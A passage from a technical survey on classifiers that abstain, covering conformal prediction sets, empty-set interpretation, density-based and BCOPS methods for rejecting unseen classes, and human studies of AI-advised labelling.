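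A KWIK learner makes sense when one error is worse than any number of abstentions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which an error has infinite loss, an abstention has finite loss, and the learner sees the correct label every time. With those losses, Chow's limit on the chance of error is zero.

### Ambiguity that the training data cannot settle

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), focuses mainly on errors that cause extreme harm. One of its eight topics is inductive ambiguity identification, which aims to build systems that detect when their training data leave the classification of a new input largely undetermined, and that ask a person only in those cases.

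The agenda illustrates the problem with an old parable about an army network trained to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. Every photograph of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank from a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness. It would presumably label an American tank in sunshine "Soviet", which would be a small wrong set for a shifted input. Tank type and brightness fit the training photographs equally well, just as two weights fitted the agent's travel costs. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that recognises which combination is missing from the training photographs and asks about it. They also relate Dietterich's story of a classifier in his laboratory that seemed to identify insects but was using the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which changed from day to day.

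Taylor and colleagues found conformal prediction insufficient as a solution. It reveals some ambiguity, because the sets for ambiguous inputs must usually contain several labels to reach the target coverage. But it assumes exchangeability, and 95% coverage is too low where one error could be very harmful. KWIK learning is closer to what they want. If one hypothesis classified images by tank type and another by brightness, the learner would return "I don't know" for the American tank in sunshine. However, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple families of hypotheses, and a version that relaxes realizability may need exponentially many labels from the user even when the hypotheses are linear.

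Disagreement between hypotheses is also less useful when the photograph shows a penguin. Every hypothesis maps photographs to the same six animals, which don't include penguins, and the surviving hypotheses might all agree on "rabbit".

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, also discusses KWIK learning under the heading of inductive ambiguity. The speaker gave a version of the talk at the colloquium where Fern presented the tests with unknown classes. Fern and Dietterich likewise took their goal, "know what they know", from Li and colleagues, and allowed both abstention and ambiguous sets as ways to reach it.

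### How people respond to small and large sets

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people act on small sets and check the rest when images are shifted. The researchers recruited 600 people online and divided them equally into four groups, which saw no predictions, the classifier's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. The top label and the top ten came with softmax scores. For each of 16 ImageNet photographs, participants chose a label from a list of 1,000 and earned 25 cents if it was correct. Four photographs were ordinary, and the other twelve had severe artificial blur, snow or frost.

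The table gives the results for corrupted photographs that were hard for the classifier. The researchers split these photographs into two groups by the size of the conformal set, which averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other.

| Help | Truth among labels shown (30-label group) | People correct | Truth among labels shown (91-label group) | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
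| Top label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten labels | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

The top label is in effect a singleton set that is almost always wrong, and showing no prediction is roughly like showing an empty set. People who saw the wrong label did worse than people who saw nothing, by about 7 percentage points in one group and 11 in the other. The 95% intervals overlap slightly for the smaller difference but not for the larger one. This is fairly direct evidence that small wrong sets do harm. Still, people didn't simply accept the top label, since copying it every time would have given scores of 0% and 10%.

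In the 91-label group, where only 20% of the ten-label lists contained the correct label, the lists lowered accuracy by 22 points, twice as much as the single label did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied on the lists too much. In written comments, 60% of those who saw one label described searching the label hierarchy for a better match, against about 23% of those who saw ten. People may search for themselves when a single label looks wrong, but assume the answer is on the list when they see ten plausible labels. If so, a wrong set of moderate size can be worse than a wrong singleton.

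Conformal sets nearly doubled accuracy in the 30-label group and made no difference in the 91-label group. The two groups contained different photographs, so this comparison doesn't show that 30 labels are inherently more helpful than 91. People without help got 52% of the 91-label group right, so those images were easier and left less room for improvement. A set of 30 is also small only in comparison with 91. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it might be best to withhold predictions for hard images that need very large sets, which amounts to abstaining.

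Unnecessarily large sets also hurt people's performance. On corrupted photographs that were easy for the classifier, its top label was always right, and people who saw that label scored 89.6%. Those who saw conformal sets, which averaged 5 labels for some images and 28 for others, scored 79.5%.

The participants do not seem to have ignored the large sets, despite the common objection that people do. Of those who received them, 48% chose every one of their answers for corrupted images from the set. Their difficulty was recognising the right label among so many. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users: an expert verifier, who always finds the true label if it is in the set, and a random guesser, who picks any label from the set. With 91 labels and 90% coverage, the verifier would be right 90% of the time and the guesser about 1%, while the participants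 were right 51% of the time. Irrelevant labels make the right one harder to recognise, and *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets which reliably included the true class often included unlikely classes too, judging by the labels that several experts had given each image.

Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence that a good classifier's wrong label can be a useful clue when it is close to the true one. They measured how far off each answer was by counting the steps between the chosen label and the true one in a tree of categories. On hard but uncorrupted photographs with smaller prediction sets, people who saw the classifier's top label were right about as often as people without help, but their wrong answers tended to be closer to the true label.

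The study did not include novel classes, and the conformal sets for the chosen images kept most of their coverage. It therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to a conformal set that omits the true class.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial on familiar data. The main experiment had 450 participants, 50 for each combination of task and assistance. Participants named an object after seeing it for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. They received no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set with the same coverage as the top three labels. Effect sizes are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium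 effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Classes | Average set size | Coverage | d, sets against no help | d, sets against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 94.1% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 91.8% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 10 | 1.82 | 98.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Sets helped most when they contained one label. Cresswell and colleagues then used a less efficient method on the emotion task, which raised the average set size to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained only one label.

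The participants knew the coverage and relied on the sets accordingly. They chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. This is sensible on familiar data, but it would be dangerous on unfamiliar inputs, where coverage can be far below the stated figure. The participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn when to distrust the sets. Users in the field often get no such feedback. Even in this experiment, sets tended to make people less accurate on objects the classifier recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

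### Sets designed for the person who uses them

A set that always contains the true label can help an expert less than one that sometimes leaves it out. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example of three labels whose true probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The imaginary expert must choose from the set. They never confuse the second label with the third, but often confuse either of them with the first. Conformal prediction adds labels in order of probability, so it can offer only the empty set, the first label, the first two, or all three. The full list works best of these, and the expert is right 49% of the time with it. A set of only the second and third labels raises this to 60%, because the expert can always tell those two apart.

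That better set omits the most likely label, so it is a small wrong set 40% of the time. The expert still makes fewer errors with it than with the full list, which always contains the correct label. If all errors are equally bad and the expert has to answer, minimising small wrong sets is the wrong objective. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. De Toni and colleagues offer a quicker procedure that does at least as well as conformal prediction, according to the procedure's own estimate of the expert's accuracy.

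Forcing people to choose from the set can work well. De Toni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who were free to leave the set did worse than people who were not. They rejected a set that contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer outside a set that lacked it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a wildfire-fighting game with 1,600 players. An AI agent scored the possible actions, and players could choose only those with scores close to the best. With a well-chosen cutoff, they did about 30% better than unaided players and over 2% better than the agent alone. Such a system depends on the set containing a good option. If a classifier with no penguin class were shown a penguin, the user would be forced to choose a wrong animal.

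*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) looks at advice and abstention more generally. Its experimental system advised on six of eight tasks and stayed silent on two, chosen at random. Because the advice was always correct, the study isolates how silence affects people's use of the remaining advice, but it cannot measure how many errors abstention prevents.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) bears more directly on the harm of a confident wrong answer. In its second experiment, access to AI advice reduced how often people said "I don't know" by about 16 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by nearly 18. It also made them much more confident. Higher stakes reduced the rise in confidence by less than a quarter and did not significantly change the other two effects.

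## The empty set as a refusal to answer

An empty set can mean either that an input resembles none of the known classes or that the classifier found many classes about equally likely. The user sees the same result for both problems.

### One test for each class

Split conformal prediction can be described as a separate test of each of the six animal labels. Each test measures how unusual the photograph would be if it showed that animal. The result is a p-value, the share of scores, including the new photograph's own, that are at least as high as the new photograph's score under that label. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above α, and it is empty if there are none.

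This is the threshold rule from the animal example in another form. A label with a score of exactly 0.8 ties with the 90th of the 99 calibration scores. Ten calibration scores are at least that high, and counting the new score makes 11 out of 100, so the p-value is 0.11 and the label stays in the prediction set. If the score were slightly higher, the p-value would drop to 0.10 and the label would be excluded.

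False rejections do not add up across the six tests, as they normally could, because a familiar photograph has only one true label and its set can be empty only if that label is rejected. When α = 0.1, this happens to at most 10% of familiar photographs, whether there are six classes or a thousand. This guarantee does not cover a penguin, which has no true label among the six.

The credibility of a prediction is its largest p-value, and the set becomes empty once α reaches it. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also define confidence, which is one minus the second-largest p-value. Suppose a photograph has a p-value of 0.04 for "rabbit" and 0.01 for every other animal. The confidence is 99% but the credibility is only 4%, so "rabbit" fits the photograph poorly, but better than any other label does. The set is empty at α = 0.1 and contains only "rabbit" at α = 0.02. *Deep Weighted Averaging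 Classifiers* (2018) recommends being sceptical of predictions with low credibility. A user who sees the credibility next to a single-label set can tell how close that set came to being empty.

In a class-specific version of the method, the test for "dog" compares the photograph only with calibration photographs of dogs. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) describes the empty set as the result for an input that conforms poorly to every class, and such an input may be considered an outlier. This description is right only if the score measures how much the input resembles each class, which the usual softmax score does not.

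### No resemblance or no clear favourite

Suppose a classifier has four classes and a probability threshold of 0.2. If it cannot distinguish between the classes, each gets 0.25 and the set contains all four labels. With six classes, as in the animal example, the same uncertainty gives each class one sixth, and the set is empty. Equal probabilities produce the full set when the number of classes is at most one divided by the threshold, and the empty set when it is higher. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, object that a probability threshold is most likely to give an empty set when a set-valued classifier ought to return every label.

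With two classes, changing the coverage target alone can turn a two-label set into an empty one. Sadinle and colleagues show that an empty set is possible only if the thresholds for the two classes add up to more than 1, while a two-label set requires a sum of 1 or less. A two-class classifier with fixed thresholds can therefore produce empty sets or two-label sets, but not both. If the threshold is 0.4 for each class, an input with a probability of 0.5 for each class gets both labels. If the user accepts lower coverage and both thresholds rise to 0.6, the same input gets an empty set.

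Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as "novelty rejection" and a two-label set as "ambiguity rejection". This interpretation works when the score is the distance to the nearest example with the same label, as in one of their examples. It fails for a threshold on softmax probabilities, because only inputs whose probabilities are split almost evenly get empty sets.

The distinction is older than conformal prediction. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, trace it to a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson. Chow's rule declines to name a class when the largest class probability is too low, which is ambiguity rejection. Dubuisson and Masson added distance rejection, which rejects an input when p(x), the density of inputs like x over all the known classes combined, falls below a threshold. Le Capitaine and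 Frélicot match ambiguity rejection under Chow's rule with the set of all classes and distance rejection with the empty set. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) lists "outlier" and "novelty" as alternatives to "distance", and "confusion" as an alternative to "ambiguity".

Ambiguous inputs and inputs far from the training data also have different causes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) attributes ambiguity to overlapping classes, or to a model too simple to represent the true boundary between them. More training data of the same kind would fix neither. Inputs far from the training data can come from gaps in that data, broken sensors, deliberate manipulation or changes over time. A sharper photograph might show whether an animal is a dog or a fox, but it would not help with a penguin, which needs a new class.

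Class probabilities alone cannot distinguish an input near several classes from one far from every class, because they have to add up to 1. Le Capitaine and Frélicot give an alternative score for each class, c / (c + d²), where d is the distance from the input to a typical member of the class and c is a constant. With two classes and c = 1, an input at distance 1 from both gets scores of 0.5 and 0.5, while an input at distance 10 from both gets about 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing each pair by its total, so that it adds up to 1, gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both inputs and removes the information about distance.

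An ordinary empty set does not tell the user in what way an input is unusual. Distance rejection has the same limitation, as an early application shows. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, had training data from only two converters, one new and one worn to the legal emission limit. Their system named a class if its probability was above 0.7, and it rejected an input for distance if the density was below 0.02. Distance rejection alone would treat a half-worn converter, which is still good, and one worn past the limit, which is bad, as equally unknown. They therefore marked out two regions in advance, one for unknown converters that were presumably good and one for those presumably worse than the worn example. They had not yet measured the false-alarm rate.

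### One density estimate per class

Hechtlinger and colleagues designed their method so that an empty set would mean a lack of resemblance. They replaced the class probabilities p(y|x) with p(x|y), the density of the input given the class. The procedure treats each class separately:

1. Split the training examples of the class into two parts.
2. Use one part to estimate the density p(x|y), which is high where examples of the class are common and low where they are rare.
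3. Work out this density for each example in the other part, and set the threshold so that a share 1 − α of them are at or above it.
4. For a new input, include the class in the prediction set if the input's density under that class is at or above the threshold.

The prediction set is empty when the input falls in a sparse region of every class, and it has several labels when the input falls in well-populated regions of several classes. For familiar inputs, the coverage guarantee is the same as before. The estimates for the classes do not have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a penguin class later does not change the estimates for the other six.

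In the two-class example with normal distributions centred on 0 and 3, the density method with α = 0.05 accepts class A for inputs within 1.96 of 0 and class B for inputs within 1.96 of 3. The table compares the resulting sets with those from a threshold on exact class probabilities.

| Input | Probability, α = 0.05 | Density, α = 0.05 | Probability, α = 0.2 | Density, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
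| 3 (centre of B) | B | B | B | B |
| 1.5 (halfway) | A and B | A and B | empty | empty |
| 20 (far from both) | B | empty | B | empty |

The density method correctly gives an empty set for the input at 20, which the probability method labels B at either setting. But with α = 0.2, it still gives an empty set for an input halfway between the classes, because the region for A ends at 1.28 and the region for B begins at 1.72.

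Credibility can still separate the two cases. The halfway point has a credibility of about 0.13, because about 13% of inputs from either class lie further from their class's centre than it does. The input at 20 has a credibility of practically zero. When the prediction set is empty, a credibility just below α may indicate a borderline familiar input, while a credibility near zero is much more likely to indicate a real outlier.

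Estimating densities for photographs is difficult because each one consists of so many numbers. Hechtlinger and colleagues used Xception, a network already trained on ImageNet, to reduce each image to 2,048 features. For each of the 1,000 classes, they fitted a kernel density estimator, which places a small bump at every training example and adds up the bumps. The estimates do not have to be accurate, since any score that ranks inputs in the same order as the true density gives the same sets.

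As a check, the researchers picked the class with the highest density for each validation image. This was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 79% for Xception itself. Some loss of accuracy is expected because each class's density is estimated without using the other classes. They suggest subtracting a multiple of the other classes' densities from each score, which sharpens the boundaries between classes.

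Using features instead of pixels also limits the method to detecting what the features preserve, so it does not solve the overlap problem that Pearce and colleagues described. A penguin with nearly the same features as a rabbit still gets a prediction set that includes "rabbit".

### Noise, paintings and a boxing match

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the ImageNet version, with α = 0.01, on 100 images of random noise. This α makes empty sets hard to obtain, because each class must accept 99% of its own held-out images. All 100 noise images still got empty sets. If they are a random sample of such noise, this is strong evidence that the method would reject at least 97% of it.

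Noise is an easy test, though. Inception-v4, an ordinary classifier run for comparison, also had low confidence on these images, giving its top label, "kite", an average probability of only 8.4%. The comparison used the network's raw probabilities, so it does not show how prediction sets built from those probabilities would have performed.

They then tested 11 abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock with α = 0.5. All 11 got empty sets, while Inception-v4 was confidently wrong on seven of them, giving labels such as "spider web", "poncho" or "ant" a probability above 0.5. But α = 0.5 is very permissive, and about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs also got empty sets at that setting. Eleven out of 11 would still be extremely unlikely at that rate, so the paintings stood out from ordinary photographs. The sample is too small to say much more. Even if the paintings were a random sample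 of abstract art, a true rejection rate of 77% would produce 11 out of 11 more than 5% of the time, and paintings by one artist resemble each other more than a random sample would.

A photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston in their 1965 rematch is a more realistic test than noise. It is also much harder to reject, because it shares people, ropes and a crowd with familiar sports photographs. ImageNet has no class for boxing. Inception-v4 gave "volleyball" a probability of 38%, and its five most probable labels were all related to sport. The density method returned an empty set only when α was at least 0.55, which allows it to miss the true label of more than half of all familiar images. At α = 0.1, it would have given the photograph one or more labels, all of them wrong.

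Raising α until the wrong labels disappear is unsafe because it can remove the true label first. For one photograph of a brain coral, the set at α = 0.8 contained "brain coral" and "coral reef". At α = 0.9 only the wrong label, "coral reef", was left, and at α = 0.95 the set was empty. The true label dropped out first because its class had a stricter threshold.

### Faces from another collection and altered images

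Another experiment used shifted inputs that still had a correct label. The researchers trained a network on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, to label faces as male or female. It was right on 96.3% of held-out CelebA images but 57.7% of images from IMDB-Wiki, another large collection of faces. CelebA's photographs are aligned to a fixed posture, and those in IMDB-Wiki vary much more.

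On CelebA, the density method worked almost ideally. The share of empty sets was roughly α, so nearly all its allowed errors were abstentions, and very few sets contained only the wrong label. The results on IMDB-Wiki were worse. At high coverage targets, the sets contained the right label much more than 57.7% of the time, but many contained both labels. At low targets, there were fewer wrong labels and many more empty sets.

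The comparison with 57.7% makes the method look better than it is, because a procedure that always returned both labels would score 100%. The method did let the user choose between kinds of failure, whereas the ordinary classifier could fail only by giving a wrong label. The method did not recover the information that the shift had removed.

The researchers also used four attacks to alter 200 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 network had classified correctly. DeepFool and FGSM were untargeted, searching for a small change that would cause any error. L-BFGS-B and PGD targeted one particular wrong label, which required larger changes. The table gives the share of prediction sets that contained the original label and the share that contained the label the attack had induced.

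| Attack | Original label, 50% target | Induced label, 50% target | Original label, 75% target | Induced label, 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 51.0% | 38.5% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| L-BFGS-B | 0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| PGD | 10.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% | 25.5% |

The prediction sets maintained coverage under the untargeted attacks, but they often also included the label induced by the attack. With DeepFool and a 75% target, at least 45% of the sets must have contained both labels. For the targeted attacks, Hechtlinger and colleagues report that most sets were empty. Empty sets protect the user from the attacker's label, but an attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from working can do so by causing them.

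Many more prediction sets included the wrong label induced by the attack when the coverage target was raised from 50% to 75%, and most users would want a target higher than 75%. The attacks were also designed to change the network's ordinary label. A harder test would use an attacker who knew about the density thresholds and could look for a change that moved the image into a dense region of the wrong class.

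### The price on familiar inputs

For a familiar input, an empty set is always an error, because one of the labels is correct. At α = 0.5 on ImageNet, the density method returned 2.7 labels per image on average, and 25.2% of its sets were empty. A user who referred every empty set to a specialist would therefore refer a quarter of ordinary photographs. About half of all sets, including the empty ones, missed the true label, so roughly another quarter contained only wrong labels.

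At α = 0.7, nine of the first 20 validation images got sets containing the true label, and nine got empty sets, including images of a grey whale and a harvester. The other two got small sets that missed the true label, with "ski" for a photograph of an alp and "sleeping bag" for one of a cradle.

Each empty set counts as one of the permitted errors, so when many sets in an in-distribution batch are empty, the other predictions can be more likely to be correct. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* describes an extreme and unusual case in which α = 0.2 and 20% of sets are empty, so most of the other predictions are probably correct.

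Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, observes that empty sets tend to be frequent only when the user sets α higher than necessary. The example with two normal distributions shows why this happens with probability scores. The best single-label classifier in that example is right 93.3% of the time, and the probability threshold rises above one half, which empty sets require, only when α is more than 6.7%. To get empty sets from this score, a user must therefore accept lower coverage than the classifier would achieve by always predicting the most probable class. The density score can give distant inputs empty sets without this loss of coverage, and the input at 20 would get one even at a much higher coverage target.

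Scores based on resemblance may make the sets for familiar images larger or smaller. Boman compared average set sizes over a range of α up to the network's own error rate. For a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100, a score based on the distance between an image's features and the average features of the class gave about 2.8 labels per set, while a score based on the softmax probabilities gave about 5.6. On ImageNet, the feature distance gave the larger sets, with 18.6 labels compared with 8.5 for the probabilities. These tests used only familiar images, so they show how a resemblance score affects set size but not how well it rejects unfamiliar images.

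### Rules that forbid empty sets

Many designers prefer to rule out empty sets. If every input belongs to one of the known classes, an empty set is always wrong. Replacing it with the most probable label can't lower coverage and might raise it. Sadinle and colleagues point out that minimising average set size favours empty sets, because they are the smallest possible. In their view, empty sets often show that the classes are well separated and that the user could set a higher coverage target.

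The simplest remedy is to replace each empty set with the most probable label. Sadinle and colleagues prove that the resulting average set size is close to the minimum for any method that never returns an empty set. The excess is at most the share of inputs whose sets were empty, and it is zero when there are only two classes.

Some scores have this rule built in. Boman describes a version of adaptive prediction sets that scores each label by the total probability of the labels ranked above it. The top label has none above it, so its score is always 0, the lowest possible, and it always enters the set.

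Keeping the top label hides ambiguity, however. If a classifier gives each of the six animals a probability of about one sixth for a photograph, the rule replaces an empty set with a single label picked by a tiny difference or a tie-break. Sadinle and colleagues therefore prefer to lower the thresholds. Their algorithm, accretive completion, lowers one class's threshold at a time, at each step making the change that adds least to the average set size. It stops when the thresholds add up to 1 or less. No set can then be empty, because if every class probability were below its threshold, the probabilities would add up to less than 1.

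With a single threshold for all classes, the equivalent is to lower it to one divided by the number of classes. For the six animals, the threshold drops from 0.2 to one sixth, so the evenly split photograph gets all six labels instead of none. For ImageNet, the threshold would be 0.001, which could add many irrelevant labels. This is one reason the paper recommends separate thresholds when there are many classes.

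Its test on handwritten digits from postal codes supports the view that empty sets can conceal ambiguity. The initial classifier had a 95% coverage target for each digit and left some of the 2,007 test images without a label. Accretive completion gave several labels to some of these images, and many of them were ambiguous even to a human reader. Coverage rose to 98%, with an average of 1.27 labels per image. For these images, a list such as "4" and "9" is clearly more useful than an empty set, and more honest than a single digit. (The next question, when the full list is the better answer, belongs with enlarged sets.)

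The argument for forbidding empty sets assumes that a true label exists. When no label is correct, as with a penguin, keeping the top label replaces an empty set with a small wrong one. Accretive completion might return more labels, but all of them would still be wrong. Hechtlinger and colleagues treat the empty set as a feature for this reason. In their closing remarks, Sadinle and colleagues similarly suggest looking for new classes among clusters of inputs with empty or highly ambiguous sets.

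Much of this disagreement depends on the choice of score. With softmax probabilities, an empty set mostly reflects evenly spread probabilities or a low coverage target, so replacing it with a longer list makes sense. When the score measures resemblance to each class, an empty set may be the only sign that the input is unfamiliar, and filling it in would remove that sign.

A designer can also separate the decision to reject unfamiliar inputs from the handling of ambiguous ones. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate rejector, a filter that runs before the classifier and passes on only inputs that resemble the training data. An ordinary set-valued classifier that never returns an empty set can then handle the ambiguity. If the filter wrongly rejects at most 2% of familiar inputs and the sets miss the true label for at most 8%, the combined error rate on familiar inputs is at most 10%.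 The user also learns the reason for each refusal, since an empty set can come only from the filter.

Such a filter depends on how well it measures resemblance, and a density estimated from the known classes contains no information about where unfamiliar inputs will fall. In a simulation by Guan and Tibshirani, a density-based method abstained on outliers much less often than one that also learned from unlabelled test data.

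## Methods built to abstain on classes never seen in training

A batch of photographs waiting for classification can contain information that the training data lack. If it includes several hundred penguins, a program can detect that part of the batch looks like none of the six known animals, even if nobody has labelled a penguin. Guan and Tibshirani used this idea in BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), which compares each known class with the whole unlabelled batch.

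### Comparing each class with the test data

BCOPS assumes that the batch, or test data, is a mixture:

f_test(x) = π₁f₁(x) + … + π_K f_K(x) + ε e(x).

Here f_k is the density of inputs from class k, and π_k is that class's share of the batch. The last term describes the outliers, which have density e and make up a share ε of the batch. The class shares may differ from those in training, so the batch could consist mostly of rabbits. But photographs within each class must look as they did in training. Blurred photographs of dogs break this assumption, and BCOPS may well treat them as outliers.

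BCOPS looks for the rule with the smallest average prediction set size over the test batch, among rules that include the true label for at least 1 − α of the inputs from each training class. If the batch contains penguins, a class never seen in training, no coverage requirement applies to them. Every label given to a penguin raises the average set size, so the best prediction set for a penguin is empty.

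The problem separates into one task per class: find a region that contains 1 − α of class k and as little of the batch as possible. The solution is to accept the inputs with the highest ratio of f_k to f_test. Guan and Tibshirani use an equivalent score,

v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_test(x)),

which puts inputs in the same order. If someone mixed equal numbers of class-k examples and unlabelled test inputs, v_k(x) would be the probability that an input at x was one of the class-k examples. An ordinary two-way classifier can estimate this probability directly, so there is no need to estimate either density.

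The algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the labelled training data and the unlabelled test data at random into two halves.
2. For each class, use the first half to train a classifier that separates labelled examples of that class from test inputs.
3. Use this classifier to score the second half.
4. Include the label in a test input's prediction set unless the input's score is among roughly the lowest α share of scores for labelled examples of the class.
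5. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every test input gets a prediction set.

Six animal classes require six classifiers, one for each class. The "dog" classifier cannot perfectly separate the labelled dogs from the unlabelled batch, because the batch also contains dogs, but the method uses only the order of the scores. Under the mixture assumption, coverage is at least 1 − α for each class however poor the classifiers are, but poor classifiers lead to larger prediction sets and fewer abstentions.

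In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a rare third source was by far the most likely origin of the input at 20. If the batch is drawn partly from that source, both known classes score practically zero at 20, and the exact rule returns an empty set. A trained classifier could not be relied on to do the same, because the source supplied only one input in a million and a batch of 10,000 would probably contain none. In practice, BCOPS needs enough outliers in the batch for its classifiers to learn from.

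### What the comparison changes

Density sets and ordinary class probabilities solve the same problem, but the density sets of Hechtlinger and colleagues divide f_k, the density of class k, by a constant, while class probabilities divide it by the density of the training data. The second quotient, called the "in-sample ratio", equals the class probability up to a constant factor.

Guan and Tibshirani compared all three in a simulation with ten features and α = 0.05. The two known classes differed only in the first feature, which was centred on 0 for class 1 and on 3 for class 2. The outliers matched class 1 in every feature except the second, which was centred on 3 instead of 0. The training data had 500 examples of each class, and the test data had 500 inputs from each class and 500 outliers. Accuracy in the table is the share of inputs from the known classes whose set contained only the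 true label.

| Method | Outliers given an empty set | Outliers given a label, out of 500 | Accuracy | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density sets | 46% | 270 | 57% | 96% | 97% |
| In-sample ratio | 20% | 400 | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 80 | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Coverage was nearly the same for all three methods, so it does not reveal these differences. The in-sample ratio did badly on outliers because only the first feature helps to separate class 1 from class 2, and the outliers look exactly like class 1 in that feature.

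Density sets use all ten features, but eight of them contain only noise. The density of class 1 depends on the sum of the squared features, which averages 10 for class 1 and exceeds 18.3 for only 5% of its members. The sum averages 19 for the outliers, so roughly half of them fall inside the accepted region. The method also ignores how the known classes differ, and it often returned both labels for a familiar input.

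BCOPS could learn that the second feature matters because many test inputs had unusual values of it. The best possible test of class 1 against these outliers would reject about 91% of them while keeping 95% of class 1, so 84% is close to the limit.

### New digits and new network attacks

Guan and Tibshirani next trained the methods on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 from MNIST and tested them on all ten digits. They used 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images and tried random forests and a form of logistic regression as the underlying classifier. BCOPS was best at abstaining on the new digits, 6 to 9, but did slightly worse than the in-sample ratio on the familiar digits.

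The in-sample ratio also beat density sets on the new digits, whereas density sets did better in the simulation. The features that separate a 0 from a 5 apparently also help to recognise that a 7 is neither. A method that does not account for unfamiliar data can therefore abstain well when the new class happens to differ from the known ones in those features, but a user cannot count on this.

The other test used records of computer network connections from a 1999 contest. The training data contained normal connections and two types of attack, smurf and neptune. The test data also contained other attacks, which made up about 3.5% of the total. An ordinary random forest correctly classified 99.999% of connections from the known classes as normal or attack, but it gave more than half of the new attacks the single label "normal", the most harmful kind of error for someone guarding a network.

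BCOPS abstained on 97.3% of connections from the new attack types and correctly labelled 99.941% of connections from known types. Guan and Tibshirani chose an α of 0.05% by estimating the outlier abstention rate from unlabelled data. Errors on familiar inputs can be this rare only when the classes are very well separated. The test data also contained thousands of new attacks for the classifiers to learn from, so a single new attack on its first day would be much harder to detect.

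### Mislabelled training data

*Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* tested whether BCOPS still abstains when some training labels are wrong. With a chosen probability, the researchers replaced each label with one drawn at random from the known classes. They used the two-class simulation described above, a simulation with ten classes, and MNIST with the digits 6 to 9 as outliers. The coverage target was 95%.

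Coverage stayed stable up to about 40% noise in the two-class simulation, and average coverage almost never fell below the target in the other two tests. However, abstention on outliers dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise in all three tests, a problem that monitoring coverage alone would have missed. Abstention then recovered as the noise increased.

The threshold likely explains the drop. BCOPS must accept 95% of the examples labelled "3", even if some show other digits. With six digits, 10% noise makes about 8.3% of the labels wrong, because a random draw sometimes returns the original label. The lowest-scoring 5% of the examples labelled "3" may then all be other digits. To accept the rest, BCOPS has to lower the threshold until it admits images that look nothing like a 3, including some of the new digits.

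The recovery may not make the classifier more useful. When most labels are wrong, the examples of every class become a similar mixture of all the known digits. A classifier can still separate that mixture from new digits, but it can't tell the known digits apart. It would abstain on new digits again, but give familiar images long lists of labels. This is consistent with the paper's suggestion that a slight rise in coverage in the ten-class and MNIST tests may have come from sets containing most or all of the labels.

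### A forest that uses all the data

BCOPS trains each classifier on only half of the data, which is wasteful when examples are scarce. *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (Han, Xu and Guan, 2024) introduces CSForest, a method that doesn't need this split. CSForest trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and treats the unlabelled test inputs as one more class.

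To decide whether a test photograph might show a dog, CSForest compares the photograph's score with that of each labelled dog photograph. Each comparison uses only the trees trained without either photograph. Each tree's random training sample leaves out any given example about 37% of the time, so roughly one tree in seven leaves out both. CSForest can therefore use every example for both training and calibration, though never for both in the same comparison.

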